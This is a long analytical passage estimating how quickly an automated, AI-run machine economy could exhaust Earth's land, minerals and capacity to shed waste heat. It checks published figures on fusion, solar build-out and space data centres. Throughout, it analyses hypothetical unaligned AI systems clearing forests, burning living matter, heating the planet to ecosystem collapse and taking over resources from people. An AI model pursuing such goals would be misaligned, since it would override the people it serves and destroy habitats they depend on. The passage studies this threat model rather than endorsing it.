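Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where P is the power the panels collect and Aₛ is the panels' albedo. For perfectly black panels and Earth's overall albedo, the extra heat is 0.3 watts for each watt of power. But the equation assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. Balbi and Lingam call the result a lower bound for that reason. For real panels, the extra heat per watt of electricity is the difference between the albedo of the ground and that of the panel, divided by the panel's efficiency.

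For example, one square metre of solar panel might turn 25 per cent of the light into electricity and reflect 5 per cent, in a place where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night.

| | On pale sand (albedo 0.35) | In place of forest (albedo 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ground absorbs | 130 W | 170 W |
| Panel absorbs | 190 W | 190 W |
| Extra heat | 60 W | 20 W |
| Electricity | 50 W | 50 W |
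| Extra heat per watt of electricity | 1.2 W | 0.4 W |

The 190 watts include the electricity, because computers turn that into heat too. The effect on the planet is somewhat smaller, because clouds and air would have sent some of the light reflected by bare sand back down. Panels on sand still add about 40 per cent as much heat per watt of electricity as a nuclear plant.

An AI that wanted to limit global heating would have a reason to replace forests with solar panels rather than build them in deserts, because forests are already dark. But forests also cool their surroundings by evaporating water, and their effect on clouds can be large, so the AI couldn't choose by albedo alone. The sea, which is also dark, would be a better site still if the AI could build panels that survived there.

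Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that perfectly black solar collectors could supply 69,000 TW before they warmed the Earth by 12 °C, about three times as much as fuels could. The collectors would have to cover 40 per cent of the planet, which is more than all of its land. The figure also assumes that they turn all the sunlight they catch into useful power. At 25 per cent efficiency, they would produce about 17,000 TW of electricity.

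Even that overstates how much panels on the ground would warm the climate. Both calculations assume that a panel replaces a patch with Earth's overall albedo, but Aaron Donohoe and David Battisti estimated in 2011 that clouds and air account for 88 per cent of the planet's reflection. Panels lie beneath them, so covering Earth's entire surface with black panels would add at most about 12 watts per square metre. With the IPCC's feedback, that could still mean around 10 °C of warming, but this is far too little to boil the oceans.

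Long before then, a solar-powered AI would run out of land. Panels of 25 per cent efficiency covering every continent would produce roughly 7,000 TW, and they would deprive farms and forests of sunlight before heat killed them. Waste heat is therefore mainly a danger if an AI runs on fuels or collects sunlight in space and beams the power down to Earth, which adds heat just as burning fuel does. Such an AI could make the land unlivable without building on most of it.

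### Making room for more heat

An AI could add waste heat without warming the planet if it let an equal amount of other heat escape to space. It could start by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The concentration is now about 430 parts per million, and each halving lets roughly 3.9 more watts per square metre escape. Returning it to the pre-industrial level of 280 would offset about 1,200 TW of waste heat, 60 times humanity's energy use today. People and most ecosystems would benefit too. Down to that level, an AI that runs on fusion and wants a stable temperature would be removing carbon dioxide as climate scientists already recommend.

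Beyond that point, the AI's methods would start to harm plants. Lowering carbon dioxide to 150 parts per million would allow about 3,000 TW of heat in total, but most plants stop growing at around that level. The AI could block sunlight instead, and Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and moving the planet into a wider orbit. To offset 10,000 TW, it would have to block about 9 per cent of sunlight, which would take about 95 million tonnes of space shades by Roger Angel's figures.

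Mullan and Haqq-Misra object that blocking sunlight takes energy, which adds more heat, and that it cannot remove the underlying limit. Balbi and Lingam add that it leaves less light for solar panels. Neither objection would matter much to an AI with fusion plants. In principle, it could release up to 121,000 TW of heat and keep the average temperature at 15 °C, but at that maximum it would have to block all sunlight. At 88,000 TW, plants would get little more than a quarter of the light they get now.

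A stable temperature therefore does not guarantee that living things are safe. The AI would have kept the conditions that suit its machines by taking away the light that feeds almost all life.

### Would waste heat boil the planet in 67 years?

The most alarming recent estimate comes from Nachtrieb and Smith, who calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They call this the "Kelvin limit" and find that it would take 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year. They express the time as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k depends on how much energy use has to multiply first:

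k = ln[(absorbed sunlight ÷ current energy use) × ((T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1)]

Here T₂ is 373 K (100 °C), T₀ is the starting temperature, and absorbed sunlight is about 6,050 times current energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith report that k is about 10, which is correct only if T₀ is near 254 K (−19 °C), roughly the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. But T₂ is a surface temperature, so T₀ should be one too. Using the actual surface temperature of 288 K lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years.

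The correction halves the power needed, from about 440,000 TW to 220,000 TW, but shortens the estimate by only five years, because energy use growing at 15 per cent a year doubles in less than five years. An earlier calculation supports the lower figure. In UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, the physicist Tom Murphy starts from 18 TW and lets energy use grow tenfold each century, as it has in the past. He finds that the surface would boil in just over 400 years, when energy use would be a little over 180,000 TW. Murphy did the calculation to show that such growth can't continue, and he stresses that it isn't a prediction.

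A bigger problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith start from all 633 exajoules of energy that humanity uses each year, but apply a growth rate of 15 per cent, which comes from data centres in recent years. Energy use by factories, cars and heating is not growing nearly that fast, and Nachtrieb and Smith themselves expect AI's electricity use to match all other electricity use only by about 2050. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, wrongly assumes that they count only the energy for running data centres.

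If 15 per cent growth applies only to data centres, starting from the 55 GW they used in 2025, the dates come about 40 years later.

| Threshold | Waste heat | If all energy use grows 15% a year | If only data centres do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C of warming, IPCC feedback | 3,500 TW | 34 years | 74 years |
| 6 °C of warming, simple formula | 10,000 TW | 41 years | 81 years |
| Moist greenhouse, simple formula | 88,000 TW | 56 years | 95 years |
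| Surface at 100 °C, simple formula | 220,000 TW | 62 years | 101 years |

The blog post makes the more important point that Earth would become unlivable for people long before it reached 100 °C. By these figures, warming would reach 6 °C 20 to 28 years before Earth reached 100 °C. If the data centres ran on nuclear plants, the plants' extra heat would make every date in the last column about seven years earlier.

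All of this assumes a century of growth at a rate that data centres have sustained for only a few years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra recount that in 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner similarly assumed that energy use would keep growing by 7 per cent a year, then typical of Western economies, and calculated that waste heat would warm the planet by about 1 °C by around 2050. World energy use has since grown by about 2 per cent a year, and waste heat has warmed the planet by a few hundredths of a degree at most. An AI with self-reproducing factories might sustain much faster growth than people have, but the recent growth of data centres is poor evidence that it could.

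Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives a much shorter deadline of 6.5 years. Zhu and Zhu say 0.3 °C remains before global warming reaches 1.5 °C. They multiply this by the heat capacity of the climate, mostly that of the upper ocean, to get 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so it would take 6.5 years to accumulate the 1.42 × 10²³ joules.

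Zhu and Zhu call this whole imbalance "un-emitted waste heat", although they also say greenhouse gases are its main cause. Actual waste heat, at 0.04 watts per square metre, equals about 3 per cent of the imbalance, and heat from data centres equals less than 0.01 per cent. Zhu and Zhu suggest that unrestrained AI growth might shorten the deadline to four or five years. AI would have to use at least 200 TW on average, ten times what humanity uses for everything, for its heat alone to do that. Zhu and Zhu are also wrong to claim that the world's ecosystems collapse at 1.5 °C. Governments chose that figure as a target because the risks grow as the planet warms.

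The oceans take decades to warm, so the temperature lags behind the heating. If waste heat grew by 15 per cent a year and the climate had the heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu use, the planet would at any moment have warmed by only about a fifth of the amount its current heating would eventually cause. Most of the damage would come after the growth had stopped. An AI that monitored only temperature could therefore commit the planet to 6 °C of warming when it had measured little more than 1 °C.

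### Could fusion plants boil the oceans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They picture an AI building fusion power plants until their heat boils the oceans. On the book's website, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they describe the most likely outcome more generally as an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources". They are much less sure of the details, and say in *Resources for Part II* that the book's extinction story isn't a prediction and that many different paths could lead to the same end.

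Seawater contains enough fusion fuel to boil the oceans away. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, makes up a small part of the hydrogen in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all of it would release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. Heating the oceans to boiling point and turning them into steam would take around 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, so the deuterium could do it more than 4,000 times over.

The oceans would boil away slowly, however. At a surface temperature of 100 °C, the atmosphere would hold roughly as much steam as it now holds air, which would lower the sea by only about 15 metres out of an average depth of 3,700. As more water evaporated, the weight of the steam would raise the pressure and therefore the boiling point, so the remaining water would have to get much hotter to boil.

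But the simple formula also overstates how much power this would take, because steam traps infrared light well. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that a planet with a hot, steam-filled atmosphere can radiate only about 282 watts per square metre, however warm its surface gets. That is about 44 watts per square metre more than Earth radiates now, or about 22,000 TW across the whole planet. If machines released more than that, Earth could not shed all the heat and would keep warming. The exact limit is uncertain, since drier regions let more heat out. If machines released 100,000 TW, the excess of about 78,000 TW would heat and evaporate the oceans in around 1,500 years.

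An AI would have reasons to stop before then. Computers that shed their heat to the air would need chips that work well above 100 °C, and fusion plants that make steam would become less efficient. With steam at 600 °C, the theoretical maximum efficiency of such a plant falls from 67 per cent in today's climate to 57 per cent if its surroundings are at 100 °C. Once the heat from another plant would reduce output elsewhere by more than the plant produced, building it would make no sense. The AI could also still block sunlight, which could keep the planet well below boiling.

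Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario is therefore physically possible, but a single well-informed AI probably wouldn't choose it. People could still be in danger, because at 3,500 TW, about a thirtieth of the power in that 1,500-year calculation, the warming could already be enough to make biodiversity collapse while the oceans stayed almost entirely liquid.

Several competing AIs might heat Earth more than a single AI would, because an AI that held back could lose out to rivals that didn't (the free-rider problem). They could agree on a heat limit, but they would negotiate it to protect their own machines, so it would probably be far too high for living things.

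## How fast could a machine economy reach the limits of land, minerals and heat?

If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would take decades to heat the planet dangerously, but a machine economy that needed no human labour could grow much faster. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that such an economy's output could double roughly every year, with no inventions beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. He sets out his calculations in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

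### How quickly could machines copy themselves?

Binder starts from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machine parts. The US government compiles detailed tables every five years, and the latest, for 2017, cover about 400 industries. Companion tables list the machinery and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points.

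The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. If nobody consumes anything, all output has one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

- x is the output of each industry.
- A is the materials, energy and services that each industry uses up per unit of output.
- D is the equipment that wears out per unit of output.
- K is the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of output.
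- g is the growth rate.

The fastest growth comes from the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible. Suppose a single industry, a robot-run workshop, owns $1 million of machine tools and makes another $1 million of them a year. If $300,000 of that output pays for materials and energy and $100,000 replaces worn-out tools, $600,000 is left for expansion, so g is 0.6 per year.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories are useless without people to staff them. As Binder notes, people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would cheaply remove the need for human workers. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

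Binder puts the maximum growth rate at 1.15 per year with today's technology, which relies heavily on fossil fuels, and at 0.48 per year if the economy ran entirely on electricity from current solar panels. Both figures assume that factories run almost continuously and that nobody spends anything on offices or other things only human workers need. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

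| Economy | Growth rate | Doubling time | From 20 to 3,500 TW | From 20 to 10,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's technology | 1.15 per year | 7 months | 4.5 years | 5.4 years |
| All-electric, with today's solar panels | 0.48 per year | 17 months | 11 years | 13 years |

Humanity's energy use would have to double about seven and a half times to reach 3,500 TW, the waste heat that could warm the planet by 6 °C if the IPCC's feedback estimate is right. It would have to double about nine times to reach 10,000 TW, the figure from the simpler formula. Solar panels on land could not supply 10,000 TW, because they would cover all the land at around 6,000 TW.

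These times leave out the years it would take to convert today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models that conversion for the United States while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, but power plants take longer because they need so much equipment. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to install, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If growth then continued at the rates in the table, a machine economy would reach 3,500 TW roughly 10 to 15 years after full automation.

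The best plan in this model hardly depends on the planner's final goal. Whether the goal is to produce as much electricity or as many shoes as possible, the planner does best by first building up the industries that make machines and switching to the final product only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible over a century would therefore put much of its early output into machine tools and steelworks, though an AI that wanted only one proof within a few days would not.

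Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought reached an estimate of about a year by a simpler method. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note has "billions", which must be an error for "trillions"), so they could in principle replace all of it in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management could shorten this. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the approach, so their agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were fully independent.

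At the faster rate in the table, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could also cause a climate problem before waste heat does. Growing at 1.15 per year to 3,500 TW would use as much energy as humanity would use in about 150 years at today's rate. If all of that energy came from fossil fuels, the carbon dioxide alone would warm the planet by roughly 3 °C. The fuel would contain around 2 trillion tonnes of carbon, about twice as much as current fossil-fuel reserves.

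### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Other production methods would suit robots better. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a machine economy using only existing or historical methods could double every four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from returning to older methods. Once labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery beats a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner also helps, because building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year.

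Energy then becomes the hardest thing to expand. A solar panel's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it, about a year for today's panels. If the payback time is T, an economy that runs on those panels cannot grow faster than 1/T, even if nothing else limits its growth. With a payback time of one year, the economy would take at least eight months to double.

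Binder therefore sketches a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build. The panel is a plastic film, less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, that robots unroll across the ground and staple down. It contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, and delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Batteries made mostly from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry power up to 1,000 kilometres. Everything is designed to last one year instead of 25.

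In about ten days, this system would produce as much energy as it took to build. After including the energy to build the factories and the delays along the way, he finds that the power supply could double every 16 days, or about every month with today's kind of factories. At 16 days per doubling, 20 TW would become 6,000 TW in a little over four months.

That pace assumes that the perovskite survives outdoors for a year, that a battery catalyst tested for only hundreds of hours lasts as long, that robots are plentiful, and that factories pass materials on with little delay. An AI model, Claude, helped with the design and estimated the size of many of the factories, and Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. More importantly, the numbers cover only the power supply. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains, which might slow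 the rest of the economy. Doubling in weeks is best read as a limit on how fast solar power could grow, and doubling in months to a year or two as a better guide to the whole economy.

### Which minerals would run out first?

The next table shows how much of each element the minimal solar system would need, in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably extract today. The last column divides reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

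| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land) | Reserves | Reserves last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | about 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | about 500 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | about 500 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | about 1,100 TW |
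| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | about 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | about 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would run short first, at three or four times humanity's present energy use. Seawater contains far more iodine than the system would need, though extracting it costs more. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but chemists can make perovskites without it, and an AI could go back to silicon panels, which need neither element. Tin is harder to replace because one of the two light-absorbing layers depends on it. A film with only the other layer would avoid most of the tin but generate less power.

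Binder's figures suggest that copper would become a constraint before solar panels covered most of the land, which is earlier than he says. Copper reserves would run out at about 1,100 TW, when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. Adding the other deposits in his table would raise the limit to only about 1,700 TW. His claim holds if geologists are right that 5 to 6 billion tonnes of copper exist, including undiscovered deposits, and if machines could reach nearly all of it.

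Copper would get steadily harder to extract. The ore miners dug in 1900 contained about 2 per cent copper, and today's contains about 0.5 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals instead of forming grains of their own. Freeing them means breaking the rock down chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. It conducts about 61 per cent as well for the same thickness, so the wires must be thicker, but they weigh about half as much as copper ones. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, so it would not run out. Nickel has fewer easy substitutes in this design, but an AI could use other batteries or collect nickel from the sea floor.

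Davidson and Hadshar go further and expect energy, not materials, to set the limit. They note that the human body consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements, which suggests that robots could too. That is far from a working design, but mineral scarcity is more likely to delay growth than to limit it permanently. Binder estimates that mining would make up only about 1 per cent of a machine economy's output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much.

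### What would mining do to land and water?

An AI could substitute other materials for scarce metals more easily than rivers could recover from the mining. At today's ore grades, miners dig about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Copper for 6,000 TW of solar panels would therefore require digging about a trillion tonnes of rock, or more as grades fell. Piled 50 metres deep, the waste would cover about 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lebanon, while the panels would cover 14,000 times as much land.

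Mines do much of their damage downstream. Many copper and nickel ores contain sulphides, which react with air and water to form sulphuric acid. The acid dissolves metals out of the waste and carries them into streams, sometimes for centuries after a mine closes. In 2015 a dam holding waste from a Brazilian iron mine collapsed, killing 19 people and sending about 40 million cubic metres of mud down the Doce river to the Atlantic, more than 600 kilometres away. Mining the copper for 6,000 TW would produce about 13,000 times that volume of waste.

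Mines also use water to separate metal from crushed rock. If that takes half a cubic metre per tonne of ore, producing the copper for 6,000 TW would require about 500 cubic kilometres of water, an eighth of what people withdraw from rivers and aquifers in a year. That is modest globally, but it would severely strain a desert region such as northern Chile, where much of the copper is. An AI would want to keep water available for its mines, and could desalinate seawater if wells ran dry, but it would have much less reason to keep acid out of a river that only fish depended on.

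Seabed mining would move the damage from land to the ocean floor. Potato-sized nodules lie on the floor of the Pacific at depths of 4 to 6 kilometres, and those in one region contain an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land. Machines could vacuum them up without drilling or blasting. But the nodules took millions of years to grow, and sponges and corals live on them because there are few other hard surfaces to attach to. Clouds of mud from the mining could also smother animals well beyond the mined area.

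### Solar panels would take the land first

At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels would need about 150 million square kilometres to supply 6,000 TW, which is all the land on Earth. The real area would be even larger, because this estimate assumes that Siberia and Antarctica get as much sunshine as a good site. Land plants store about half a watt per square metre in new growth, so a panel on average land would supply about 80 times as much power as the plants it replaced. An AI that valued only power would strongly favour replacing plants with panels.

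A machine economy could start with deserts, dunes and bare rock, which cover roughly 25 million square kilometres. That is enough for about 1,000 TW of solar power, or 50 times humanity's present energy use. Deserts have far fewer animals and plants than forests. Solar panels on pale sand would add about 60 watts of heat per square metre, which over the whole area could warm the planet by 2.5 °C or a little less.

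After the deserts, an AI that didn't need to feed anyone might use farmland. Fields and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, which is room for another 1,900 TW. Many wild species could survive this, but few of those that live on natural grassland would, and people would starve. But an AI would have no particular reason to take land in that order. If a forest stood beside its factories and the nearest desert was 3,000 kilometres away, it might clear the forest to avoid building long power lines.

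The living world already has little spare capacity. People take about 30 TW of plant growth, according to *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium*. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* cites researchers who estimate that people take 30 per cent of plant growth, above their zone of increasing risk, which ends at 20 per cent. Ecologists find that the number of species in a region rises roughly with the fourth root of its area. By that rule, clearing half of a forest region would eventually eliminate about 16 per cent of its species, and clearing nine-tenths would eliminate about 44 per cent.

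Solar panels on every continent would also warm the planet, perhaps by around 5 °C. But the warming would approach 6 °C only when almost no land habitat was left. With ground-based solar power, habitat loss would therefore cause most of the damage on land before heat caused comparable harm.

Once panels covered the land, replacing one-year films would take about 10 billion tonnes of plastic a year, more than 20 times what the world now makes, so an AI would probably switch to panels that last longer. It might also float panels on the sea, where they would shade the algae that feed most marine life.

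### Fusion would leave more land but add more heat

Suppose fusion plants needed about as much land as today's nuclear plants, roughly 2.6 square kilometres per gigawatt, and wasted as much heat. If they stopped at 3,500 TW of heat, their 1,200 TW of electricity would take 3 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of India. Solar panels would need 30 million square kilometres, the area of Africa, to generate the same electricity.

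The computers might take more land than the power plants. If they gave off 250 watts per square metre, like Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, they would cover nearly 5 million square kilometres. About 95 per cent of the world's land would still be free of power plants and computers, but the warming could make ecosystems collapse even there.

Fast growth would also leave less warning, because the oceans take decades to warm in response to added heat. If energy use grew at a rate of 1.15 per year, the Earth's surface might have warmed by only a few tenths of a degree of the eventual 6 °C when machines reached 3,500 TW of power use.

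Binder considers solar power a better way to grow quickly than fission or fusion. Nuclear plants are large and slow to build, and no commercial fusion plant exists yet. A fast-growing machine economy would therefore probably compete with living things for land first. Fusion would matter more if an AI ran out of land and wanted to keep growing on Earth.

### Is living matter worth burning?

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use up the biosphere for energy. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

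All living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *The Woody Planet*. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of it, including 315 billion in wood, while all animals, including people, hold about 2 billion. Dry living matter weighs roughly twice as much as the carbon in it, the ratio used in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, and releases about 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns. Burning all of it would therefore release about 2.2 × 10²² joules, equal to about 35 years of humanity's energy use.

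Spread over the land, the energy in the biosphere comes to nearly 150 million joules per square metre. Sunlight delivers about 17 million joules per square metre a day, so the biosphere holds about nine times a day's sunlight. This is close to the factor of about ten that Soares recalls, if that factor is relative to one day of sunlight.

Burning all living things would give an AI a large amount of energy, but only once. Solar panels on the same land would generate that much energy as electricity in about six weeks. If a power plant turned a third of the heat from burning into electricity, the panels would match the plant's output in about two weeks.

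An AI's best reason to burn a forest would be to get started faster. The minimal solar power system takes about 36 million joules per square metre of panel to build, and the living matter on an average square metre could supply nearly 50 million joules of electricity. An AI could therefore clear a site and use the trees to power the construction of the panels that replaced them. But those panels would generate as much energy as they took to build in only ten days, so the gain is small unless the AI is racing a rival. The same trees would supply only about 4 per cent of the energy needed to build today's panels.

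Living things would not be an especially good source of carbon either. Panels on all the world's land would need about 22 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly for plastic, or 4 per cent of the carbon in living matter. Fossil-fuel reserves contain about 1,000 billion tonnes, in a much more convenient form than mixed forest. Human bodies would be almost useless as fuel, since burning everyone on Earth without wasting any heat would supply only about a day and a half of humanity's present energy use.

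Living things are in more danger because of the land they occupy than because of the materials they contain. An AI would rarely have a reason to clear a forest for the wood alone, though it would probably use the wood if it had already decided to clear the forest.

### Would growth really be this fast?

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair reading, because the growth rates are upper limits for an economy that has already automated everything it needs.

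Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade. He objects that it essentially assumes AI stays as capable as it was in 2023, when it has already improved. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, the sceptic points out that earlier technologies also transformed the economy without making growth explode. But none of them could replace every worker, and workers are an input that factories cannot make. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI and robots will be able to replace every worker.

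Incomplete automation could limit growth more than Binder suggests. If robots could do 19 tasks in every 20, people could all move to the remaining task and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects machines to learn the last task by then. But 20-fold growth would raise the economy's power use from 20 TW to only 400 TW, far below the heat limit of 3,500 TW. To reach that limit with today's workforce, robots would have to do at least 174 tasks in every 175. A few jobs that are hard to automate, such as repairing chip-making tools, could therefore keep the machine economy well below the heat limit until machines learned to do them.

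Chips might also slow growth more than the tables imply. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment a machine economy needs, and that producing more of them early could make up for long lead times. He also admits that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. That seems a serious possibility, because a table of an industry's total purchases in dollars cannot show that only one company makes a particular machine. If chip production took five years to double and limited everything else to the same pace, the economy would take about 37 years to reach 3,500 TW instead of about a decade.

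Governments could slow the build-out too. Binder thinks they would struggle to stop it, since a country that banned robot factories would fall behind one that allowed them. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times as much production. But a delay would give people more time to notice the effects on land and water, and to decide how much of either to give up. Regulation would matter much less once an unaligned AI controlled the factories.

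An AI with modest goals might stop growing early. If it needed a gigawatt to guard a statue, for example, 25 square kilometres of solar panels would be enough. The turnpike theorem applies to an AI that wants as much as possible of something over a long period, not to one that has a limited task and little to gain from doing it slightly better. However, competition could push even a modest AI to keep growing, because a larger neighbour might threaten it. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years.

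### Which limits come first?

An AI that used solar panels would start to run out of barren land at about 1,000 TW and would run out of all land at about 6,000 TW. One that used fusion could make ecosystems collapse at 3,500 TW of heat, while today's radiators would be adequate up to about 12,000 TW. In both cases, living things would be in serious trouble at a much lower output than the machines would, but if output doubled every year, the machines would reach their own limits only two or three years later.

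The table gives electricity for solar power and heat for fuels, including those for fusion. The heat figures use the IPCC's feedback estimate and assume the AI does nothing to cool the planet.

| Power level | What happens | Living things | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 TW, solar | Caesium and iodine reserves run out | More mines and polluted rivers | Need seawater iodine or different panels |
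| About 500 TW, solar | Tin and nickel reserves run out | Mining may spread to the deep sea | Pay more for metals or change designs |
| About 1,000 TW, solar | Panels fill the world's barren land, and copper reserves are nearly gone | Lose farms, grassland or forest to any further panels | Switch to aluminium and keep growing |
| 3,500 TW, fuels | Earth eventually warms by 6 °C | Ecosystems could collapse worldwide | Work almost normally |
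| About 6,000 TW, solar | Panels cover all land | Almost no land habitat remains | Need the sea or another power source to grow |
| 7,000 TW, fuels | Earth eventually warms by 12 °C | Humid heat becomes deadly where most people live | Need chillers more often |
| 12,000 TW, fuels | Earth eventually warms by 20 °C | Most large animals and forests are probably gone | Simple radiators start to fall short |
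| About 25,000 TW, fuels | Earth starts losing its water to space | Mainly microbes survive | Need heat-resistant designs |

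## Would a growing AI move its industry into space and leave Earth alone?

A machine economy that doubled every year could reach the limits of Earth's land or its capacity to shed heat within a decade or two. Carl Shulman expects growth to continue in space. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, his 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he says the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does.

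Shulman's argument relies mainly on heat. Nuclear plants could supply a vast amount of energy on Earth, he says, but with too many of them "eventually the oceans would boil". The programme's introduction calls waste heat the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around. It is at least harder to avoid than a shortage of copper, which has substitutes. Computers orbiting the Sun would get around the heat limit because they wouldn't all have to shed their heat through one planet.

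Shulman expects industry to grow on Earth first. He describes growth that starts wherever governments allow it, spreads to those places' trading partners, and then moves into the oceans and space. He points out that most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, where nobody uses it. He adds that a rich society could choose to protect nature by keeping the oceans free of floating solar panels and putting its computers in orbit.

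An unaligned AI would have no such motive. Shulman says AIs that took over "might do the same thing", but he means that they too might grow rapidly until natural resources ran short. Whether they would spare the oceans while growing depends on how the cost of building in space compares with that of building on Earth.

### Data centres in orbit in 2026

Companies already plan to put AI computers in space. On 25 November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). A notice from the regulator, the FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application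 for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes SpaceX calling the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of the Sun's power.

*Starmind* (Canales, 2026) explains that the licence requires SpaceX to launch only one satellite by November 2033. SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of computing in orbit every year, which it says would take thousands of launches a year. Regulators have cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket it would use, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the gap between 145 launches and thousands doesn't depend on Canales's judgement.

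The computing hardware in orbit so far is tiny. The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one NVIDIA H100 processor in 2025, and a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run a language model. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for space with SpaceX.

The most detailed public comparison of costs is Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). It estimates what one gigawatt of computers would cost over five years. Each estimate includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware.

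| Where the computers are | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels and gas plant | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels and enough batteries to do without the grid | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

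Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought thinks $100 is possible if each Starship flies about ten times. Orbit's main attraction is constant sunlight, which gives a panel three to five times the energy it would get at a good site on the ground. The main drawback is the difficulty of repairs. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, a satellite loses about 38 per cent of its computing power in five years.

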